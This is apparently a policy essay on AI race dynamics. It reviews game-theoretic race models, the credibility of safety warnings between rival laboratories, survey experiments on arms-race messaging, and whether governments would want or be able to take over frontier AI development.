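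Revealing capabilities can reduce or increase risk-taking, depending on how close two states are. If they learn that one is far ahead, the one behind sees little point in taking risks to catch up, and the leader can be careful. If they learn that they are almost level, both cut safety drastically to get ahead.

Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In a highly decisive race between equals, a slightly lower safety level almost guarantees victory, so each state undercuts the other until little safety is left. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are equal soon have little reason to cut safety, because the extra risk barely improves their chance of winning. A state that knows only its own capability adjusts more slowly, and if it is weak it may still gamble in case its rival is strong. Public information is therefore the worst case only when a race is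 highly decisive. The working-paper version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explicitly attaches this condition to the Armstrong result. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch comes when *m* is 6, where a performance lead of 0.3 gives an 86% chance of winning.

Even then the difference may be small. The Armstrong formulas describe the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. With these values, they give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

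In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that the top AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety, which the Armstrong model does not predict. Some uncertainty about how research will turn out could explain this. They also advise readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

They find some support in history. The missile gap is their example of a large supposed lead that nobody could check, since Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proof. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, and the United States rushed to launch its own within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have stayed out of the nuclear race.

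The cases fit the model rather loosely. The United States responded to the supposed missile gap by building more missiles, whereas the model is about building one technology less carefully. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. This seems plausible, though the politics of the 1960 election might have produced a large missile force anyway.

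They also consider the case where the loser's work can cause a disaster too, as it presumably could with AI. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care, much as with pollution. When states don't know their capabilities and enmity is 1, making the winner and loser equally responsible for safety can halve the precautions they take.

### Warnings that look manipulative

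In the models discussed so far, states learn about each other without anyone having to tell them. Real governments and companies learn much of what they know from people with a stake in their decisions. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), adds this problem. Each of two competing laboratories has a private system for detecting that its AI is becoming dangerous. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that starts the project has to pay for it and may lose its place in the race, but both laboratories remain exposed to the danger if it doesn't.

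A rival's warning looks manipulative because the rival gains if the listener slows down. As an invented example, suppose laboratory B thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest kind of model is dangerous. Laboratory A's tests raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. If B trusts A to report honestly, an alarm raises B's estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. But if B thinks A would announce an alarm half the time even when there was no danger, an alarm raises the estimate only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or 17%. If B would fund a safety project once its estimate reached 50%, it would do so in the first case but not in the second, although A's evidence is the same in both.

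The paper derives two results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", named after systems that stay in their old state after conditions have changed. Because the laboratories fear losing their position, they demand so much evidence of risk before acting that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The second is that selective disclosure can undermine trust in shared evidence. A laboratory that publishes its most frightening test and withholds the reassuring ones may frighten its rival less, because the rival expects it to select results this way.

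A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. But a laboratory that can repeat a test of dangerous behaviour probably has an AI system of similar ability, and in the other two models, rivals of similar ability have the most reason to cut corners on safety.

Governments face the same problem. A Chinese official may distrust a warning about uncontrollable AI from an American executive who supports export controls. The official has less reason to doubt the executive's claim that AI is powerful, because the executive's company is spending billions of dollars on it. The official could therefore believe that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous. The ICML model doesn't include this selective distrust, which would explain how a sound warning could encourage pursuit as well as fail to encourage restraint.

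Trust matters even more in a related model. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its finding in his newsletter *Import AI 468* that two firms with little trust in each other's rationality always race to ruin. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop at once or race to ruin, and both outcomes are stable. In the model, greater transparency can at first tempt a firm to exploit the other's restraint, and it makes stopping secure only once each firm can detect cheating quickly.

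### Which belief each warning changes

People who warn about AI seldom tell governments exactly how capable a rival is. They mostly talk about what the winner would gain, what the loser would suffer and what might happen to everyone. These can all go into the Armstrong model through enmity. The model fixes the value of winning at 1 and of disaster at 0, but on any other scale

enmity = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster).

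Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly point out that enmity can be high because two states hate each other or because the technology would make losing very damaging. The table below uses invented values and keeps the leader's advantage at 0.3.

| What officials come to believe | Winning | Losing | Disaster | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% |
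| The winner gains much more than they thought | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.75 | 60% |
| A rival that won would dominate them | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Losing control would be much worse than they thought | 100 | 50 | −100 | 0.25 | 0% |
| All of these | 200 | 0 | −100 | 0.67 | 55% |

A warning that AI will decide wars makes officials see more to gain from winning, more to lose from defeat, or both, which makes the race more dangerous. A warning that a disaster would be worse than officials thought makes them more careful. (The zero risk is unrealistic, because this model assumes that full precautions always work.) Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the harm from a disaster increases. The usual warning about superintelligence makes all these claims at once. With these numbers, it raises the risk on balance, and officials would have to value a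 disaster at −200 to bring the risk back to 40%.

The safety of the leader's AI depends on the enmity of the team behind, because the leader is trying not to be overtaken. If the United States is ahead, a speech in Washington about military dominance could make American AI less safe by alarming Beijing, even if no American official believed the speech.

A warning may instead raise the perceived *chance* of disaster. Suppose both teams learn from the warning that every safety level gives only half the chance of success they had expected. This halves the value of both overtaking the leader and giving way to it, so the team behind makes the same choice as before, and neither team becomes more careful. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader still picks a safety level of 0.6, but its AI now has a 30% chance of success instead of 60%.

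Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, similarly finds that the size of a possible disaster doesn't change the advantage of deploying first. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly everything. If the AGI goes wrong, both suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it. This loss is in the payoffs for going first and going second, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If successful AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10 and either player's AGI has a 60% chance of being safe, the advantage of going first is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, whether the loss from a disaster would be 100 or 100,000.

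The result is worse if each player thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, equal to the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. If each side gives its own AI a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%, the total advantage of going first is 80 when the harm is set at 100, and 160 when it is set at 500. Tan notes that the leaders of several AI companies have justified their work on roughly these grounds. A government that believed a warning about losing control, but thought its own engineers were more careful than foreign ones, would have the same reason to hurry.

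Tan and Emery-Xu give their players different choices, so they disagree about whether fear of disaster helps. The states in Emery-Xu's model can take more precautions. Tan's players can only go first or let the other go first, and he assumes that waiting doesn't change the likelihood of a disaster. If one side's waiting made the other hurry less, or gave both more time for safety research, the cost of disaster would matter again. Governments can probably both take precautions and choose whether to wait, so Tan's result that the cost of disaster cancels out is best read as a limiting case.

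Claims about a rival's progress affect the perceived lead. At enmity 0.5, cutting that lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the modelled chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. Claims that progress will be fast and certain make a race seem more decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded hype of this kind may add to the risk. Some laboratory evidence supports the concern about falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were ahead in a simplified race were less likely to choose the unsafe option, and those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the analysis accounted for their position and how the game had gone. However, the participants were playing a game and did not have to answer to military leaders or a legislature.

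### Staying out of the race

None of the three models lets anyone decline to race, so they leave out the clearest way a warning could backfire, which is by leading a government that was not racing to start. In the Armstrong example with enmity 1, the leader expects only 0.3 from the race and the team behind expects 0. If a world without powerful AI were worth 0.5 to each of them, both would prefer that nobody built it, but the model doesn't allow that choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this omission and note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

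Even if a perceived chance of disaster makes no difference during a race, it could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to enter one, because it makes racing less attractive relative to staying out. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two players choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. If both models are right about the situations they describe, warnings about losing control of AI do the most good before a race begins.

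*Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns points to two countries' decisions about whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it still gets 3 and the other gets 0. The lone racer gains nothing extra because it might lose control of its own AI. Neither country therefore has a reason to break a mutual agreement, but each has reason to fear that the other will. The points are assumptions, and an official who expected AI to bring lasting military dominance would give the lone racer much more than 3. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could move countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

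Fear encourages restraint only under certain conditions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can develop AI at full speed or at a slower, safer pace. Below a certain level of disaster risk, no agreement to go slowly can last, no matter how quickly each firm would catch the other cheating. A warning that raised the perceived risk above that level could make an agreement possible. But unless cheating is detected instantly, racing also remains an equilibrium, so two firms that fully understood the danger might still race because each expected the other to. The number of competitors also matters in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which assumes that each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger. With four laboratories, each weighs its gains from speed against a quarter of the danger.

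Tan's model suggests that campaigners could also push for the prize to be shared. If the runner-up could count on half the value of a successful AI, the motive to deploy first would disappear. In the Armstrong model, a credible promise to share the benefits would also weaken the motive to race, because it would raise the value of losing. Claims that the winner will rule the world make such a promise harder to believe.

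## Whether officials would want to take control

The models of racing assume that governments want to win. When Tomasik posted his argument on LessWrong in 2013, one commenter doubted that governments would notice there was anything to win. The commenter wrote that most were "still in the process of noticing the internet" and that probably nobody in them had the job of noticing that AI could be dangerous. The commenter also argued that big companies are good at denying that a start-up threatens them, and that governments are bigger and better at denial. If governments seemed to be in denial about AI, the commenter added, "we should probably encourage it".

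No government could overlook AI by 2025. But officials can hear a warning about superintelligence and still not want to take over its development. They may not believe the warning, or they may believe it but expect no benefit before they leave office, think that private companies should do the work, or need those companies too much to confront them.

### Officials who heard the claim and rejected it

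Sam Altman reportedly sought billions of dollars from the US government in 2017, claiming that the money was needed to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One intelligence official looked into the claim and judged it a sales pitch. The story comes from a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). According to the summary in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman made the claim repeatedly, and when officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project.

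This is one unnamed official's judgement, and it was about China, not about whether AGI was possible. Still, the officials asked where the claim came from, and at least one of them checked it, as a sceptic would hope. Altman's request for money probably made them more suspicious, as the model of laboratories that distrust each other's warnings would predict. If they had believed him, the obvious response would have been to fund OpenAI, not to take it over. OpenAI later got billions of dollars from Microsoft.

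Eight years later, White House officials rejected the idea that AGI was near. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reported. His boss, David Sacks, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Fortune (2025). Sacks argued that those narratives had assumed one model would suddenly pull away from the others and become AGI, but that the leading models were instead clustering around similar scores.

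This was weak evidence that AGI was far off, since several companies can improve quickly while staying level with each other. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was exactly on trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. People in Washington drew conclusions from the famous name OpenAI had given to a modest upgrade.

Companies had also begun to talk differently about AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term", according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, accused him of trying to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. Tegmark can't prove that this was Altman's motive, but a company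 has reason to exaggerate AGI when it wants investment and to play it down when it fears new rules, so officials may hear both from the same people.

Some officials also distrust the people who give the warnings. Dean Ball, who left the White House that August, said his impression of the Biden administration was that people worried about existential risk had been "useful idiots" for others who wanted to insert a political agenda into AI. Someone who thinks this can dismiss a warning without considering whether it's true. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar writing for Perry World House, suspects commercial motives. He notes that the companies that would profit from AGI also advocate safety rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete, and that defence contractors benefit from talk of a Chinese victory. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. Such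 motives are a good reason to check claims about AGI, but they don't make the claims false.

### Officials who believe it and still leave AI to companies

Officials in the Biden administration took AGI more seriously. Axios reporters, whom Transformer quotes, wrote in January 2025 that senior officials brought up China in every private conversation with them and planned each step to stop China from getting ahead in AI. The administration nevertheless left American laboratories in private hands. Officials who feared that a rival would get AGI first could instead try to slow the rival down, as the administration did with its chip controls.

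A short term in office can also make a takeover unattractive. Suppose a minister puts the political damage from taking over a laboratory at 10 and the credit for a success at 40, but sees only a 20% chance that the success will come before she leaves office. Her expected credit is 8, so she leaves the laboratory alone. If a warning persuades her that AGI is close and the chance is 50%, her expected credit is 20 and the takeover looks worthwhile. But politicians can also get credit for starting a project. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, although even a second term would have ended in January 1969.

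Other officials oppose government control on principle. Adam Thierer makes the case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process in which competing firms discover which ideas work. If the state owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He objects to government shareholdings as a "soft" form of nationalisation, and would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes or general regulation. Someone could agree with Thierer and still expect AGI next year, so a more frightening warning wouldn't necessarily change their mind.

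Talk of a race can even strengthen the case for leaving companies alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Krishnan defined victory as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said in an interview described in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). The article summed up the administration's attitude to companies with a phrase from Sacks, "let them cook". A government with this goal wants its companies to sell more, and seizing them would probably put off foreign customers.

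The administration did not apply the principle consistently. As Axios noted, it required chipmakers such as Nvidia to give the government a share of their revenue from sales to China, and by mid-2026 officials were discussing federal stakes in AI companies.

Officials may also depend on the industry for money, jobs and political support. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Transformer lists these ties, along with a political fund of more than $100 million that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched to support friendly candidates. The ties don't prove that anyone changed a decision, but politicians who hope for that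 money have a reason not to threaten the companies that provide it.

Chinese leaders have fewer objections to directing private firms, but they seem to want something other than superintelligence from AI. The Five-Year Plan that China published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. A government that thinks this way may direct companies towards useful applications without trying to build a superintelligence.

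### What could make officials want control

American officials probably voice fear of a rival more readily than any other motive. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI at a public event with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer. He used the campaigners' term, but for a foreign danger rather than the one they warn about. Vice President Vance similarly worried that China might not join a pause.

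Officials may also want to control a technology that experts describe as decisive, even if no rival is close. How far they would go depends on how soon they expect it. An article in Lawfare, responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that if superintelligence is only three years away, national security powers can justify nearly anything to get there first, including nationalising laboratories. If it is a decade away, governments have time to build trust and researchers have time to work on safety. Claiming that AI is both decisive and imminent is therefore more dangerous than making either claim alone.

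Promises about AI appeal to officials' desire for prestige more than warnings do. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman told him by phone that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, described this as an appeal to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. On Altman's timeline, Trump would still be president when the success came, so his short term wouldn't be a problem. But Altman was offering him credit for what private companies would build, and Trump could claim that credit without owning OpenAI.

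Warnings about losing control of AI are most likely to strengthen distrust of private owners. It is hard to justify letting a company's shareholders control a product that might kill everyone. The R Street Institute describes calls for nationalisation after ChatGPT appeared, and again after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public immediately. These calls came from commentators and politicians, so they don't show that the government was about to act. An official who distrusts companies might also take control of AI to slow it down rather than pursue it.

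A typical warning about superintelligence can strengthen at least three of these motives, and which one is strongest may depend on what the official already fears. The same warning makes an official worried about China think that China might get superintelligence, and one worried about billionaires think that a billionaire might.

### Experiments on messages about racing and risk

Survey experiments can show which part of a message changes people's minds. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the earliest on an AI arms race, with a sample of 2,000 American adults in 2018, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it. All the respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

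- A nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article about the risks of an arms race said that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

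Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, whereas a backfire would have increased it. The nationalist article did not noticeably increase support for military AI.

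All participants had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show what that claim does by itself. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war as the Musk article but had no clear effect. The difference may be due to the wording, the speaker or chance. With three articles and two questions, there were six possible effects to test. If none of the articles had a real effect, the chance that at least one result would still pass the usual 5% test is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), treating the six tests as independent.

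Experiments have found that people are more likely to support autonomous weapons if they hear that others are developing them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Colgate Maroon-News report of a lecture. In an earlier study, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, followed up a survey by Charli Carpenter that had found widespread opposition to such weapons. Support rose significantly when he told people that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. But in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) acknowledges that he used a convenience sample and that none of his messages described the weapons as worse than the alternatives. He strongly suspected that such a message would have increased opposition.

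*AI on the Battlefield?*, a more recent experiment with 2,500 American respondents, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rises when people learn that either rivals or allies are already developing them. An ally's weapons are not much of a threat, so fear may not explain the whole effect. People may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries are building it. News of foreign competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit military AI. Zhang and Dafoe likewise found almost no relationship between people's answers to their two questions, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people apparently support both building the weapons and negotiating limits on them.

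A Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinions changed once people believed another country was working on them.

Information about danger can matter too. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a preregistered experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about targeting risks, such as mistaking the target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. The result for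 enemy type doesn't contradict the other experiments, which involved a rival that was itself building the weapon.

These experiments suggest that news of a rival's weapons raises support for building them and that warnings about what could go wrong can lower it. But they concern weapons and arms races, and superintelligence might be different. The closest test of an extinction message is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey from a Harvard book event in March 2026. The audience rated the risk, their confidence and the priority of reducing it before and after the talk. People who go to a talk on extinction aren't typical, and there was no comparison group. The questions also couldn't detect a backfire, because someone can want to prioritize reducing the risk and think the best way to do that is for their own country to build AI first.

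### From the public to officials

None of these experiments tested race or extinction messages on national officials or legislators, and research on what officials think about AI is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 and identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. Both studies surveyed local officials, who don't decide whether to build a superintelligence, and the earlier one asked its 690 respondents about technologies such as autonomous vehicles and surgery.

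Ordinary citizens' survey answers may be a better guide to how officials would respond than they seem. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and concluded that researchers had overstated the differences between the two groups. Officials who learned that China was building a weapon might therefore respond in the same direction as Horowitz's respondents. But officials would also have classified information, budgets and advisers, which survey respondents don't have.

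Public opinion is a much poorer guide to policy. A 2018 poll for Amnesty International found that 52% of Americans and 59% of Russians opposed lethal autonomous weapons, while both governments resisted a treaty to ban them. Opinion can also change quickly. Responsible Statecraft reports that in Gallup's polling, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China fell by 23 points between 2023 and 2026, so people might now react differently to the messages that Zhang and Dafoe tested in 2018. Horowitz points out that most citizens know little about foreign policy and base their views on how elites present an issue. If officials shape public opinion, surveys may partly reflect what they have already said.

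Officials' private beliefs may also differ from what they are willing to recommend. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found a noticeable range of opinion, but many participants described "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of survey respondents reported professional pressure. The study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that officials who express doubts about the race narrative in an anonymous survey might still go along with it in meetings.

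### What disbelief protects against

An official who thinks AGI is a fantasy won't nationalise a company to get it, or start a secret project to build it before China does. This disbelief protects against the worst outcomes that Tomasik's friend feared, but it doesn't prevent more ordinary forms of state pursuit of AI. Krishnan and Sacks rejected the idea that AGI was imminent while working for an administration that wanted more data centres, fewer rules and more AI in the Pentagon. Disbelief also gives officials no reason to restrain companies trying to build AGI.

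The protection may not last, because officials often base their beliefs on public events. If one disappointing product could persuade the White House that AGI was not imminent, an alarming one could change its mind. In 2026, less than a year after dismissing the idea, Krishnan helped broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. He may have had practical reasons unrelated to AGI. He announced his departure that June, and Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported no reason for it. Whatever he believed, a government that relies on a few advisers' scepticism can lose it when they resign.

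A visible incident could change officials' minds even faster, and its details would affect what they wanted next. If a Chinese AI system shut down an American power grid, American officials would have a reason to build a stronger one. If an American company's own model caused the outage by accident, they would have more reason to restrain or take over the company. Either way, they would have to decide quickly, having just seen proof that AI is powerful. Officials who had ignored every earlier warning would decide without having thought about whether anyone could control what they were about to build.

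## Whether governments have the expertise to take over AI development

In the 2013 discussion of Tomasik's essay, one reader doubted that governments would build advanced AI first, since they seemed to have trouble with websites that only store and retrieve records. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, had opened two months earlier and enrolled six people on its first day.

Another reader answered that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), had invented the internet, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was ahead of everyone in cryptography, and that governments are rich enough to hire the smartest people. Someone replied that above a certain salary, smart people care more about their work and colleagues than about earning more. This reader guessed that many top programmers would rather earn $150,000 at Google doing good than $200,000 from a government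 doing harm.

### The record in computing

DARPA succeeded mostly by paying other people to do the work. Its staff chose the problem and set the budget for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but a company called Bolt Beranek and Newman built the machines that connected the computers. The NSA succeeded by doing its own research. In the 1970s, IBM engineers designing a new encryption standard found a powerful way to attack ciphers, then learned that the NSA already knew about it. Academics didn't publish the method until around 1990. The NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, also worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, several years before university researchers did.

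Cryptography shows that government scientists can stay ahead of everyone else for years. But it needed little besides mathematicians, and in the 1970s hardly anyone else was trying to hire them. AI development requires much more than skilled researchers, and governments have to compete with many other employers for them.

DARPA has also tried to build intelligent machines. In 1983, partly out of fear of Japan's announced plan for a "fifth generation" of computers, it began a programme called Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. The programme paid for useful work on chips, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, but it came nowhere near its original goal of machine intelligence (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The money could not make up for ideas and hardware that did not yet exist.

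### Money, computers and people

Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Sam Altman's prediction that governments would probably "out-resource any private company" once they became serious about superhuman AI. So far, companies have spent far more on AI than governments have. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in its 2025 financial year. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. It also asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

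The Genesis Mission, the American government's programme of AI for science, also relies on private companies. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD pledged more than $1 billion to it, and the White House was expected to add $100 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), a Russian news report. A linked computing network is meant to bring together two gigawatts of capacity by 2030, partly by drawing on commercial cloud providers.

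In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers had grown from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 AI chips. El Capitan, which the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000. The chips are of different types, so these counts are only a rough guide to the machines' relative computing power.

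The gap in pay is even wider. In 2025 the ordinary federal pay scale topped out at $195,200. That June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reason to exaggerate a competitor's offers, but even much smaller packages would far exceed what a government department could pay.

Governments have tried to recruit anyway. The US Office of Personnel Management launched Tech Force in December 2025, offering about 1,000 engineers two-year posts at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The Pentagon uses it for its own recruiting drive, War Force, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited better than its salaries would suggest, hiring senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they joined to test AI for dangers, which supports the 2013 reader's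 point about motivation. A secret project to beat China would attract different people, and probably fewer who worry about losing control of AI.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Rich governments sometimes fail to adopt an innovation that poorer organisations adopt easily. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers an explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that whether an organisation adopts a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much the organisation has to change to use it. An innovation costs a military less if civilian buyers are already paying for the underlying technology. Change is easier for an organisation that defines its purpose broadly, spends a lot on experiments and is too young to have fixed habits.

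Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise their fleets around carriers. Few countries mastered carriers because they required both a lot of money and major organisational change. Nuclear weapons were very expensive, but air forces that already had bombers could use them without major reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires a militant group to recruit, train and think differently. Young groups took it up more readily than older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA.

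Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the US government could borrow enough money. The organisational demands look harder to meet. An AI laboratory changes its plans when an experiment fails, buys computing power at short notice and gives thousands of chips to a young researcher with a good idea. A government department is constrained by yearly budgets, competitive tenders and grades of seniority, most of which exist for good reasons. Horowitz's theory implies that a ministry would struggle to build such a laboratory, even if its minister were alarmed enough to try.

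Horowitz's theory is about adopting innovations that someone has already demonstrated, so it applies better to armies learning to use AI than to states trying to invent superintelligence. In a 2018 article, he compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine rather than with any single weapon, and stressed that companies were leading its development. A government can also avoid much of the organisational problem by taking over a laboratory that already works, provided the laboratory keeps working afterwards.

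### What governments can compel

A government can take over companies without the expertise to run them if it keeps their managers in place. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The secretary appointed the companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government. The seizure failed within two months because the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not take the mills without authorization from Congress.

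The objection that governments are bad at software applies mainly to building AI, which requires expertise. Controlling the people who build it requires law, money and leverage. Officials have at least six ways to exert that control, but each leaves them unable to control something important.

**Procurement terms** are the easiest to use. A government can make its contracts depend on which uses a company allows, where it stores data and how it vets its staff, but it can't make the company sign. A contract worth at most $200 million gives officials little leverage over OpenAI, which was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in late 2026. Officials have more leverage if they can also scare away a company's other customers, for example by forbidding military suppliers to use its models.

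People need a **security clearance** to work on classified projects. In 1954 the US government revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He could no longer advise the government on nuclear weapons, but he kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton. A clearance matters only to people who want to do secret work. Requiring one for all frontier research would exclude many of the people a state project would need, because non-citizens can rarely get full clearance. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had done their first degree in China, slightly more than had done it in the United States.

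Export controls can stop a company from selling chips or models abroad. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States as an export to that colleague's country, so an order could bar some of a laboratory's foreign staff from technology their colleagues can still use. Officials can use these rules to block a sale or a release, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, but they can't use them to make anyone develop new technology.

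The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further by letting the president make companies fill government orders before anyone else's, direct scarce materials and demand information. President Trump's first administration used it to get ventilators from General Motors during the pandemic, and Biden's officials used it to obtain safety test results from AI companies (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in early 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

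The Defense Production Act's priority powers exclude contracts of employment. A president could therefore use them to tell Nvidia which customers' chips to make first, but not to order an engineer to come to work. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could use the act to make a company retrain a model or create one that it doesn't sell.

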